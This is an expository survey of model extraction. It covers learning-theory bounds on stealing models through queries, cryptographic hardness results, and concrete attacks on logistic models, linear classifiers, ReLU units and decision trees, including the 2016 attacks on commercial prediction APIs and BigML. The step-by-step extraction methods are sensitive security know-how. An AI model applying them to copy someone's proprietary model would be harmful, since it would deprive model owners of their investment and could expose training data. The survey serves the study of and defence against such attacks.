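# Which Model Classes Can Provably Be Stolen Through Queries, and Which Cannot

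## What stealing a model through queries means, and what a proof about it can say

Model extraction, or model stealing, means reconstructing a machine-learning model just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. A company that sells predictions over the internet keeps the model's parameters on its own servers because collecting the data, finding a good design and training the model all cost money. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for an attack. A thief wants the model without paying to develop it. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private copy to study, for instance to find inputs that fool the original or to work out whose records were in its training data.

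Learning theorists studied the problem long before security researchers did. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave a learner two routines: EXAMPLES, which returns random inputs on which a hidden function is true, and ORACLE, which evaluates the function on an input the learner chooses. Valiant also noted that if a cipher withstands an attacker who chooses the messages to encrypt, nobody can efficiently learn its encryption function. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, classified queries by type and counted how many of each type a task requires. In security research, Lowd and Meek attacked linear classifiers in 2005, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial-style prediction interfaces in 2016. In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues connected such attacks to active learning, the branch of learning theory in which the learner chooses its own inputs.

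### The game

A model class is a set of functions, such as all decision trees with at most s leaves. The target is one member of the class, and the attacker knows the class but not which member is the target. A query is an input the attacker chooses, and the reply is the target's output on it. Learning theorists call this a membership query because, for a yes-or-no function, the reply shows whether the input belongs to the set of yes-inputs. Random examples are input-output pairs whose inputs come from some distribution, so they give the attacker less control.

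Replies also vary in how much information they contain. A classifier may return raw scores, probabilities, or only the winning class, which is called hard-label access. This difference can determine whether an attack works. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their exact attack fails when the service returns only labels.

Exact recovery means finding a model that agrees with the target on every input. It doesn't require finding the same weights, which is impossible for a ReLU network, a neural network whose units output max(0, t), because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Approximate recovery requires only that the copy's average error on a stated input distribution be at most some epsilon. Since a random sample can be unrepresentative, the usual definition also allows the learner to fail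 with a small probability delta, which is why it is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Both goals measure agreement with the target rather than performance on its task, so a copy that corrects the target's mistakes is a worse reconstruction even though it does the task better.

A proof must also specify what form the copy can take. Proper learning requires the copy to belong to the target's own class, so someone stealing a decision tree must produce a decision tree. Improper learning allows the copy to be any program that runs efficiently.

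### Few queries, many steps

The number of queries an attack needs and the computing time it needs can lie very far apart. Suppose the class is finite and the attacker finds any member that fits m random examples. A member whose error exceeds epsilon fits one random example with probability below 1 − epsilon, and fits all m with probability below (1 − epsilon)^m. Adding this up over the whole class gives a sufficient number of examples:

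m = (1/epsilon) · (ln(size of the class) + ln(1/delta))

Because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size, about 70,000 examples are enough for 1 percent error with 99 percent confidence, even for a class of 2^1000 functions. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, concludes more generally that polynomially many examples suffice even for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, where "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the size parameters. But the learner still has to find a function that fits the examples, and trying all 2^1000 candidates is infeasible.

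Angluin describes an even starker case, in which the learner submits a whole hypothesis and receives either a confirmation or an input on which it is wrong (an equivalence query). The learner keeps a list of all N candidates and submits the function that takes the list's majority vote on each input. Every counterexample eliminates at least half the list, so about log N rounds suffice, although for most classes no computer could hold the list. No prediction service offers equivalence queries. An attacker can imitate one by testing the hypothesis on random inputs, but the test can miss rare disagreements, so the copy may not be exact.

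### Too little information

Angluin proves a lower bound for the class of functions on n-bit strings that output 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. Exact recovery needs 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case, which is more than 10^30 for n = 100. The proof uses an imagined opponent who has not yet settled on the string and answers 0 to every query. Each answer rules out only the queried string, and while two candidates remain, the attacker cannot know which is right. The proof relies on no unproved assumption, and the bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

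Yet the constant function 0 is wrong on only one input. Its error under the uniform distribution is 2^−n, so approximate recovery takes no queries. For an arbitrary distribution, a number of random examples linear in n is enough, because the special string either is likely to appear among them or is so rare that missing it adds almost no error.

Neural networks can contain the same trap. Jagielski and colleagues use three ReLU units to build a function of one input coordinate that is nonzero only on a short interval. They add up k such functions, one per coordinate, and pass the sum through another ReLU that outputs zero unless all k coordinates fall in their intervals. If each coordinate has p possible values, finding the nonzero region takes about p^k queries in the worst case. For ten 8-bit pixels (k = 10, p = 256), that is about 10^24 queries, even though the first hidden layer has only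 thirty units. Efficient algorithms for exact recovery therefore have to assume that the network is not of this kind. A thief who wants predictions on ordinary images does not need to find the nonzero region, but an auditor looking for a planted trigger might care mainly about that region.

### Too much computation

Now consider a case where information is plentiful. Alice publishes a number N, the product of two large secret primes p and q, each of which leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. Anyone can encrypt a message x as x³ mod N (for x sharing no factor with N). Alice decrypts by raising the result to the power d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3 mod N, which she can do because she knows p and q. With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and d is 27; the message 2 becomes 8, and 8^27 mod 55 is 2 again. Let the target be one bit of the output of Alice's decryption function. The two primes describe this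 target completely, so by the formula above a modest number of examples determines a good copy, but computing that copy is difficult.

A cryptographic assumption is an unproved claim that a particular problem has no efficient solution, accepted because long and serious attempts to solve it have failed. Here the claim is that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover a random x from x³ mod N with more than a negligible chance of success. In a 1994 article that Servedio recounts, Kearns and Valiant used such assumptions to prove theorems about learning. Suppose an efficient thief could copy decryption functions from random examples. An eavesdropper could then pick random messages, encrypt them with the public N, and give the thief the pairs of ciphertext and message, which are exactly random examples of Alice's decryption function. The thief would return a program that decrypts most fresh ciphertexts,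 so the eavesdropper would have broken the code without learning p or q. Converting a solver for one problem into a solver for another in this way is called a reduction. If the code is secure, no such thief can exist. The argument works for any program the thief might return, so it also rules out improper learning.

However, this argument covers random examples but not queries, because the eavesdropper can encrypt whatever she likes but cannot get a ciphertext of her choice decrypted. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (journal version 1995) extends the argument to queries by assuming encryption that stays secure even against someone who can obtain decryptions of chosen ciphertexts. Under that stronger assumption, no efficient attacker can learn to predict arbitrary Boolean formulas, even with queries. Hardness against queries follows more directly from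 pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions that no efficient questioner without the key can tell from random ones.

### The wrong form of output

A third kind of hardness disappears if the attacker may write the copy in a different form. A three-term DNF formula is an OR of three ANDs, for instance (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND NOT x4) OR x5. Multiplying out, as in school algebra, turns any such formula into an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or negated variables. There are only about (2n)³ possible clauses. The learner starts with the AND of all of them and, for every random example with label 1, deletes each clause that is false on it. This never deletes a clause of the target, because the target's clauses are all true on examples with label 1. The remaining formula fits every example, so the counting argument applies.

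If the copy must itself be a three-term DNF formula, the same task becomes intractable from random examples, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. Servedio gives a reduction from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Each vertex becomes a string with a 0 at that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere, labelled 1. Each edge becomes a string with 0s at its two endpoints and 1s elsewhere, labelled 0.

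- A valid colouring yields a formula. For each colour, AND together the variables of all vertices that do not have it. A vertex string satisfies the term of its own colour. An edge string satisfies no term, because its endpoints differ in colour and so every term includes at least one of them.
- A fitting formula yields a colouring. Colour each vertex by a term that its string satisfies. If two neighbours shared a term, that term could contain neither of their variables and no negations, so the edge string would satisfy it too, against its label.

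A proper learner that ran on this list of strings with a small enough epsilon would therefore decide colourability. Choosing inputs helps when the formula has few terms. Servedio lists query algorithms that learn DNF formulas with k terms in time polynomial in n and 2^k, but Feldman proved in 2009, on the same assumption about NP, that proper learning of formulas with many terms stays hard even with queries. Proper learning of decision trees faces a similar obstacle. These results do little to deter someone who only wants a working copy.

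### What choosing the inputs adds

A parity function has a hidden subset of the n input bits and outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1. An attacker who can query the function sends, for each position i, the string whose only 1 is in position i. The reply is 1 exactly when bit i belongs to the subset, so n queries recover the subset exactly.

Random examples also work, provided every label is correct. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in n unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the system by adding equations to cancel unknowns. If each label is flipped independently with some probability, say 10 percent, adding equations also adds their errors. The sum of 50 such labels is correct with probability 1/2 + 0.8^50/2, which is only about seven millionths above 1/2. Finding the hidden subset from random examples with flipped labels is called learning parity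 with noise, or LPN. The fastest algorithm that Servedio reports, due to Blum and colleagues in 2003, takes time 2^O(n/log n), and researchers commonly believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Noise hardly matters when the attacker can make queries, even if the target repeats its wrong answers so that asking twice is useless. The attacker picks a random x, queries it, then queries x with bit i flipped. Without noise, the two replies differ exactly when i is in the subset. With 10 percent noise, that comparison is right 82 percent of the time, and a majority vote over a few hundred random x settles whether i is in the subset. A 2008 theorem of Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans extends this kind of robustness to flips chosen by an adversary, for parities and for any function that is a sum of parities with small total weight, as long as the learner needs to do well only on uniformly random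 inputs.

Like parities, functions that depend on only k of their n input bits seem much easier to learn from queries than from random examples. Given two inputs with different outputs, an attacker changes half of the bits in which they differ, keeps whichever half of the change still alters the output, and repeats. About ten queries locate one relevant bit among a thousand. The attacker can then learn the whole function in time polynomial in n and 2^k. From uniformly random examples, the best known running time still grows roughly as n^(0.6k).

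The single-string function is the reverse case, because queries are nearly useless against it but one random example with label 1 reveals the secret string. Valiant included positive examples in his protocol for this reason. A hardness result proved for random examples therefore does not carry over to an attacker with queries, and a model owner who relies on a hardness result has to check which kind of access it assumes.

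### What the theorems assert

Calling a class provably easy means that one algorithm recovers every member of it in polynomial time. The proof does not establish that a particular commercial model belongs to the class, or that its replies are as precise and noise-free as the algorithm requires. The polynomial may also be large. For example, the clause-deletion method above extends to k terms, but its running time grows as n^O(k), so it is already very slow for k = 5 and a thousand inputs.

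"Provably hard" usually means hard in the worst case, where no efficient algorithm succeeds on every model in the class. Most of the models could still be easy to steal. Cryptographic proofs give a stronger guarantee because Alice draws her primes at random, so the thief fails on typical keys and not just on a few unlucky ones. But models built from typical keys are not typical of the models people train. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that learning unrestricted circuits is intractable under cryptographic conjectures, while more restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. The theorems don't show that models produced by ordinary training are hard to steal.

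Except where the obstacle is missing information, the proofs also depend on unproven assumptions. For now they have to, because if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a fitting circuit for any sample, and every class of small circuits would be easy to learn approximately. Some assumptions are much safer than others. In 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived the hardness of several simple classes from a new conjecture about random constraint problems. Allen and colleagues refuted the conjecture a year later, so in 2016 Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved a somewhat weaker version of the DNF result from a more standard assumption.

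## Linear and logistic models

A linear classifier multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and predicts one class if this score is positive and the other if it isn't. Logistic regression also converts the score into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias, and w·x the sum of each input times its weight. Both models are very easy to steal, and simple enough that we can show exactly how much harder theft becomes when the owner withholds the probability or when some replies are wrong.

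### Solving for the weights

Taking the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), reverses the conversion:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each reply therefore gives the attacker a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. With d + 1 equations, none of which follows from the others, the attacker can solve for all the unknowns. With fewer, infinitely many models fit the replies. The easiest choice is to query the all-zero input, where the log-odds equal the bias, and then, for each position, the input with a 1 there and 0s elsewhere, where the log-odds equal the bias plus one weight. For a model with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, three queries are enough:

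| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | bias = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | first weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | second weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

No query depends on an earlier reply, so the attacker can send all the queries in one batch. Random inputs also work, because the equations they produce are almost never redundant.

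Exact recovery needs exact probabilities. If the service returns only the three decimals in the table, the attacker gets weights of 2.000 and −0.996 and a bias of 0.498, which is still a very good copy. Rounding causes larger errors in the log-odds when the probability is near 0 or 1. A probability of 0.9994 has log-odds of 7.4, but rounding it to 0.999 gives 6.9. A probability of 0.9996 rounds to 1.000, whose log-odds are infinite. A careful attacker therefore picks inputs for which the model's probabilities are near 0.5.

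With c classes, the usual model is a softmax. Each class has its own weights and bias, and the model raises e to the power of each class's score and divides by the sum of the results. There are now c(d + 1) parameters. In the ratio of two classes' probabilities the sum cancels, which leaves

ln(p_i/p_j) = (w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j)

So each reply gives c − 1 linear equations, and the same d + 1 queries give all the differences between the classes' weights and biases. The attacker needs only these differences, because adding the same amounts to every class's weights and bias leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The ratio method fails for one-vs-rest models, which train a separate logistic model for each class and then rescale their outputs to add up to 1. For these models, the attacker has to solve the equations numerically.

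Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, solved both kinds numerically, with the same sort of optimisation used to train such models. On a five-class task with 105 inputs, and hence 530 parameters, 530 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on every input tested. Half as many queries gave at least 99.75 percent agreement. For the softmax model, the ratio method would need only 106 exact replies.

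### Prediction services in 2016

When Tramèr and colleagues tested model-stealing attacks, the prediction services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values along with the predicted class. The researchers trained models on public data and then tried to copy them through queries. For two-class logistic models that they ran locally, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the targets on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

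They then attacked four models they had trained on Amazon's service. Each theft took between 278 and 1,485 queries, cost between 3 and 15 cents, and finished within two and a half minutes. The copies again matched the originals on every tested input. Stealing a model of handwritten digits with 64 inputs and ten classes took exactly 10 × 65 = 650 queries. The other three took more work because Amazon, by default, divided each numeric input into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The attackers first had to find the bin edges by searching for values where the output jumped. They could then isolate a single weight by specifying a single input, because Amazon's service let them omit the other inputs, which then contributed zero to the score.

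The researchers owned all of these models, so the experiments show what the interfaces leaked, not that anyone had stolen a business's model. But the number of queries depends only on the number of parameters, so a logistic model trained on a million records takes the same d + 1 queries to extract as one trained on a thousand.

A copy can also expose the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a 412,160-parameter face recogniser for 40 people, then worked offline on the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40. The same reconstruction would have needed about 20 times as many queries against the original. Kernel logistic regression, which scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, leaks data more directly because those examples are themselves unknowns in the equations an attacker solves. Tramèr and colleagues solved a system with 1,490 unknowns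 and obtained images that resembled the 20 handwritten digits stored in the model.

Rounding the probabilities was a weak defence. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack on softmax models. Rounding to two or three made the attack less accurate, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels.

### When only the label comes back

Under hard-label access, the attacker learns only whether the score is positive. Doubling all the weights and the bias changes no label, so the attacker can at best recover them up to a common positive factor. This is enough to reproduce every label, but not a logistic model's probabilities.

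The attacker looks for points on the decision boundary, where the score w·x + b is zero. A line segment between two inputs from different classes must cross this boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Twenty queries locate the crossing to within a millionth of the original distance. Each crossing gives one linear equation in w and b, so for a model with d input features, d crossings in general position determine the weights and bias up to scale.

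In the example above, the model puts (0, 0) in the positive class and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the negative class. Two binary searches from the origin find boundary crossings at (0, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0). If the attacker sets the bias to 1, the crossing at (0, 0.5) gives a second weight of −2, and the crossing at (−0.25, 0) gives a first weight of 4. These weights and bias are twice the true values, and the label at the origin confirms that their signs are right. The copy labels every input correctly, but it gives a probability of 0.73 at the origin instead of 0.62.

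Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave a version of this attack that keeps the error small however many inputs there are:

1. Start from one input in each class and change the first into the second, one coordinate at a time. When the label flips, the coordinate that has just changed must have a nonzero weight. Since the scale is arbitrary, call the size of that weight 1.
2. Binary-search along this coordinate for a point almost on the boundary, then move one unit away. The score there is now about 1 unit from zero.
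3. From that point, move along each other coordinate in turn, doubling the step until the label flips, and then binary-search for the exact distance. If the flip comes at distance t, the weight has size 1/t, and the direction of the move gives its sign.

Step 3 finds each weight to within a factor of 1 + epsilon, using about log(1/epsilon) halvings plus the doubling steps. Because each error is proportional to its own weight, the weight vector is off by at most epsilon times its length, whatever d is. If the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution (independent bell curves for all coordinates) and the boundary passes through the origin, two classifiers disagree on a fraction of inputs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by pi. So the copy's error is at most about epsilon after roughly d log(1/epsilon) queries, plus more doubling steps if the weights differ enormously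 in size. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf, 2026) reports an upper bound of O(d log(1/epsilon)) for ordinary computers, however much the weights differ in size.

Lowd and Meek modelled a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter with the lowest-penalty change, not to copy the filter. For that, it is enough to know which input has the most weight relative to the penalty for changing it. Their spam filters had about 290,000 yes-or-no features, mostly recording whether a word was present, so a binary search couldn't try intermediate values. On such inputs, they proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature ever affects the label, even for someone who knows the weights. If the other weights and the threshold T are whole numbers, and the given feature has a weight between 0 and 1, that feature matters only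 if some of the other weights add up to exactly T. Deciding that is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Still, their algorithm always finds a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes, and in the experiments it never exceeded the minimum by more than half. With a list of 1,000 common words, it took a median of 10,000 to 25,000 queries, depending on the filter.

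Angluin's lower bound of 2^n − 1 queries for exact recovery from labels also applies to linear classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, because for any n-bit string, some linear classifier outputs 1 on that string alone. Its weights are +1 where the string has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and its bias is set so that only a perfect match gives a positive score. If the owner returns exact probabilities, n + 1 queries are enough, because the inputs in the table above consist only of 0s and 1s.

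### Why fewer labels are not enough

No search method can do much better than d log(1/epsilon) label queries. The proof uses classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin, so each corresponds to a direction in d-dimensional space. It starts with a packing, which here is as large a set of directions as possible such that any two of the classifiers disagree on more than 2·epsilon of all inputs. In two dimensions, about 1/epsilon directions fit around the circle, and each further dimension multiplies the number by roughly 1/epsilon, which gives (1/epsilon)^(cd) directions for some constant c.

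Any copy is within epsilon of at most one classifier in the packing, so a copy with error at most epsilon identifies which one is the target. There are at most 2^m possible sequences of m labels. To tell all the classifiers apart, 2^m must be at least (1/epsilon)^(cd), so m must be at least c·d·log2(1/epsilon). This bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and chooses each query based on earlier replies.

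By the same argument, probabilities are much more useful than labels. A label carries one bit, while a probability with the 16 significant digits that Amazon returned can carry about 53. Tramèr and colleagues ran the Lowd–Meek attack, which uses only labels, on the same two-class models that equation solving had copied with 41 queries. It needed about 2,050, or 50 times as many. They also tried repeatedly training a copy and querying the points where it was least certain, which gave a rougher copy, with 99 percent agreement, after 827 queries. Softmax models took more queries, an average of 26,000 for 99.9 percent agreement. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes the theft perhaps 50 or 100 times more expensive, which matters little when the original price is a few cents.

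An attacker who cannot choose the inputs needs more labels. According to Krivcenko and colleagues, learning from random examples takes on the order of d/epsilon labels. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 for d = 100 and epsilon = 0.001, against about 1,000 with chosen queries. They contribute a quantum algorithm that needs only O(log(d/epsilon)) queries, because one quantum query can evaluate many inputs in superposition, so the limit of one bit per query does not apply. An attacker could use it only if the owner ran the model on a quantum computer and accepted such queries.

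### When some of the replies are wrong

So far every reply has been correct. Wrong replies matter most when one of the outputs is rare, as with a single ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, w·x − t). Suppose that the inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the weight vector has length 1 and the threshold t is 4. The unit is then active (its output is above zero) on a fraction p of inputs, about one in 32,000. An attacker who queries random inputs needs about 1/p queries on average to get a nonzero reply. Because the unit is linear wherever it is active, d + 1 queries close to that input then give the weights and the threshold. The total is on the order of 1/p + d queries.

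If all replies are correct, the attacker does not have to wait for a nonzero reply. The attacker can pick a random direction and query two points at distance 10,000 from the origin, one in that direction and one in the opposite direction. With d = 100, w·x will typically be around 1,000 at one point and −1,000 at the other, so a threshold of 4 makes little difference and one of the two replies is almost certain to be nonzero. The same method finds a point in the rare class of a linear classifier.

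An adversary can defeat the shortcut by changing the reply to 0 at every input far from the origin, and nowhere else. The shortcut then returns only zeros, but a ReLU unit still describes the target almost perfectly, because Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions lie at a distance of about 10 and practically never reach the altered region. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) turns this into a lower bound. If the direction of w is random, any query outside the altered region hits the active region with probability only slightly above p. Until one does, the attacker cannot distinguish the target from the constant 0. Any attacker who wants an average squared error below about p therefore needs roughly 1/p queries, or more precisely 1/p^(1−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as d grows.

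The attacker also needs on the order of d queries, because replies to r queries reveal information only about the component of w in the subspace spanned by those r inputs. For a random w, this component accounts on average for a fraction r/d of the squared length. Both bounds hold regardless of the attacker's computing power.

The paper's main result is a polynomial-time algorithm that nearly achieves this minimum. It allows an adversary to corrupt the replies in any way. If opt is the smallest average squared error that any single ReLU unit achieves against the corrupted replies, the algorithm finds one with error at most a constant times opt, plus epsilon. For weight vectors of length at most 1, it needs

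d · polylog(1/epsilon) + Õ(min(1/p, 1/epsilon))

queries, where polylog means a fixed power of the logarithm and the tilde hides further logarithmic factors. The minimum appears because, once p is well below epsilon, the constant 0 is already good enough.

The algorithm meets the two query requirements one after the other. It tries a small grid of guesses for the length of w and the threshold, and for each guess it converts the replies into labels by checking whether they exceed a small cutoff. The problem is then to learn a linear classifier from labels that are sometimes wrong, and an earlier query algorithm does this well enough to find a rough direction with about 1/p + d queries. From then on, the attacker queries only inputs on which its current copy is active. These overlap substantially with the inputs on which the target is active, so nearly every reply is informative, and about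 d queries per round are enough to improve the direction. The algorithm corrects the length and threshold separately, because errors in them would otherwise obscure the signal about the direction. Finally, the attacker chooses among the copies produced by the different guesses. Comparing them on random inputs would take on the order of 1/epsilon² queries, so the algorithm concentrates on inputs where two copies differ, which reduces the number to a power of log(1/epsilon).

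The theorem describes a malicious adversary, but an owner could deliberately corrupt answers in the same way by returning a default answer for implausible inputs, and ordinary customers would never notice. In the example, the thief would need about 32,000 extra queries, which would cost roughly three dollars at Amazon's 2016 price. The defense would affect only a thief who cares about the rare active region.

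Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that an attacker who can't invent inputs, and can only query a pool of m random ones, needs about d/(p log m) replies, even if every reply is correct. Finding one active input no longer helps much, because a random pool in high dimensions contains no close neighbours to query next. The attacker has to find about d active inputs separately, so the number of queries grows with the product of d and 1/p instead of their sum. For d = 100 and p = 1/32,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, this raises the number of queries from about 32,000 to about 3.2 million.

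## Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at a time, such as whether a person's income is above 40,000. The input starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each answer, and ends at a leaf, which holds the output. Because the output is constant within a leaf and jumps between leaves, the equation-solving attack on logistic models doesn't work here. The attacker has to find the tests instead, and the difficulty depends on whether a reply identifies the leaf the input reached or gives only that leaf's label.

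### When the reply identifies the leaf

If every leaf gives a different reply, an attacker can use the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which starts from a random input and changes one feature at a time to see which changes lead to another leaf. In their example, the features are a size between 0 and 100 and a colour, and the first query, size 50 and red, reaches leaf 2. Size 0 leads to leaf 1 and size 100 to leaf 5, so the path to leaf 2 must include tests on size. A binary search finds that the reply changes at 40 and at 60. The attacker then keeps the size at 50 and tries every colour, and only red leads to leaf 2. Leaf 2 therefore contains exactly the red inputs with sizes above 40 and up to 60. The attacker repeats this process from each newly discovered leaf until no new leaves appear.

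This procedure finds every leaf, provided no test separates values closer than the precision of the binary search. If it missed one, we could choose, among all pairs of a visited leaf and a missed leaf, a pair whose paths separate deepest in the tree, say at a test on size. The attacker varied the size while exploring the visited leaf, and so found an input that takes the other branch at that test. That input's leaf shares more of its path with the missed leaf than the visited leaf does, which contradicts the choice of the pair.

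The number of queries is modest because each leaf is a box, meaning that it allows a fixed range of values for each feature. If both ends of a feature's range lead to the same leaf, everything in between does too, so two queries are enough to rule out a test on that feature. Each boundary that does exist takes a binary search of about log2(b/ε) queries, where b is the length of the range and ε the precision. The same new leaf can't turn up along two different features, because a box containing both altered inputs would also contain the original one. With m leaves and d numeric features, the total is therefore at most about

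m · (2d + m · log2(b/ε))

Tramèr and colleagues prove a looser bound, on the order of m²·d·log(b/ε), and a bound on the order of m·d for yes-or-no features.

Even an attacker who can't invent inputs needs few queries if the tree is small. Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, consider a fixed pool of n inputs and a tree in which every leaf has its own label. They show that, for any constant number of leaves, d + log n queries are necessary and sufficient to label the whole pool, up to constant factors. But their upper bound grows exponentially with the number of leaves.

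### What BigML's replies gave away

BigML returned a confidence score with each prediction, computed from the training records at the leaf. The label and score together often identified the leaf, although the service wasn't designed to reveal it. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features. If the next test concerned a missing feature, the service returned the prediction stored at that point in the tree, along with a list of the features involved. This allowed a faster, top-down attack. The attacker submits an empty input to get the root's prediction, fills in one feature at a time to find which one the root tests, and then does the same at the next level.

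Tramèr and colleagues downloaded eight trees that BigML users had made public and simulated the attacks on them. The table shows results for five of them. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the copy matched the original.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct replies | Complete inputs: queries, agreement | Missing features allowed: queries, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057, 100% | 29,609, 100% |
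| Medical charges | 49 | 49 | 5,966, 100% | 1,788, 100% |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722, 100% | 1,150, 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324, 87.2% | 21,808, 99.7% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652, 92.5% | 4,013, 100% |

Both attacks were perfect whenever every leaf had a distinct reply. Trees that predict a number usually meet this condition, because two leaves rarely share both the same number and the same score. When leaves share replies, changing a feature's value can lead to a different leaf without changing the reply, and the attacker misses the test on that feature. The researchers set up their own credit tree as a paid model on BigML and stole it from a second account in about ten minutes with 1,150 queries, so stealing the tree would be cheaper for a customer who wanted more predictions than that.

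Removing the scores would block the attack on most classification trees, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test whether trees can be stolen from labels alone. Removing the scores would not stop an attacker with access to the hardware. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes an attack that uses traces the computation leaves in the hardware to copy trees running inside an enclave, an isolated area of a processor. The copies were more accurate than those of the 2016 attack on all but one of the datasets tested.

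### Writing a tree as a sum of parities

Exact recovery can take exponentially more queries when the attacker sees only labels and not leaf identities. A function that outputs 1 on a single n-bit string is a tree with n + 1 leaves that checks the bits in turn and outputs 0 at the first mismatch. With leaf identities, path-finding recovers this tree in about n² queries, or 10,000 for n = 100. With labels alone, Angluin's lower bound is 2^n − 1 queries. An efficient attack that uses only labels therefore has to accept some error or assume that the tree is shallow.

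The best-known such attack applies to trees whose inputs and outputs are bits. It is convenient to write each bit as +1 or −1, because the parity of a set of bits is then just their product. Every function f of n such bits is a weighted sum of parities, in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x)

The sum runs over all 2^n sets S of input positions, and χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x at the positions in S (1 for the empty set). This is the Fourier expansion of f, and the weights f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients. The product of two different parities averages to zero over all inputs, so f̂(S) is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x). For the same reason, the squares of the coefficients add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1.

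Take the tree "if x1 = +1 output x2, else output x3", which has four leaves. The expression (1 + x1)/2 equals 1 when x1 = +1 and 0 when x1 = −1, and (1 − x1)/2 does the opposite. So

f = (1 + x1)/2 · x2 + (1 − x1)/2 · x3 = x2/2 + x3/2 + x1x2/2 − x1x3/2

Any tree expands this way. A leaf at depth k corresponds to a product of k factors of the form (1 ± x_i)/2, which equals 1 on inputs that reach the leaf and 0 on all others. Multiplying it out gives 2^k parities, each with coefficient 1/2^k or −1/2^k, so the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1. The tree is the sum of these products, each multiplied by its leaf's label, so for a tree with s leaves the absolute values of all coefficients add up to at most s. In the example they add up to 2.

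This bound lets the attacker ignore small coefficients. Let θ = ε/s, where ε is now the error the attacker will accept. The squares of all coefficients smaller than θ add up to at most θ·s = ε, and at most s/θ = s²/ε coefficients are θ or larger. Let g be the sum of the terms with these larger coefficients. The average of (f − g)² is then at most ε. The sign of g differs from f only on inputs where f and g are at least 1 apart, so it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

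### The Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm

The attacker still has to find the large coefficients among 2^n candidates. Kushilevitz and Mansour published an efficient method in the early 1990s, and *On the Structure of Boolean Functions with Small Spectral Norm* (2013) also credits Goldreich and Levin's 1989 work. The algorithm sorts coefficients into groups and discards whole groups at once:

1. Put all the coefficients into one group. Define a group's weight as the sum of its squared coefficients, so this group has weight 1.
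2. Split every group in two, according to whether the set S contains the next variable. After k rounds, the sets in a group all contain the same selection from the first k variables, and may contain any of the others.
3. Estimate the weight of each group and discard those with weight below θ², which can't contain a coefficient as large as θ.
4. After n rounds, each remaining group contains a single set S. Estimate f̂(S) by averaging f(x)·χ_S(x) over random inputs.

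Since the weights add up to 1, at most 1/θ² groups can survive any round.

Step 3 depends on choosing the inputs. Consider the group whose selection from the first k variables is S. The attacker draws a random suffix z for the last n − k bits and two independent random prefixes y and y′ for the first k. The attacker queries both combinations and computes

f(y, z) · χ_S(y) · f(y′, z) · χ_S(y′)

The average over many such pairs approaches the weight of the group. For a fixed suffix z, the average of f(y, z)·χ_S(y) over all prefixes y is Σ f̂(S ∪ T)·χ_T(z), where T runs over all sets of the remaining variables. The square of this sum, averaged over all z, is Σ f̂(S ∪ T)², which is the group's weight. Each pair's two independent prefixes give two independent estimates of the sum, so their product is an unbiased estimate of its square. Random examples can't replace these queries, because two random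 inputs almost never share a long suffix.

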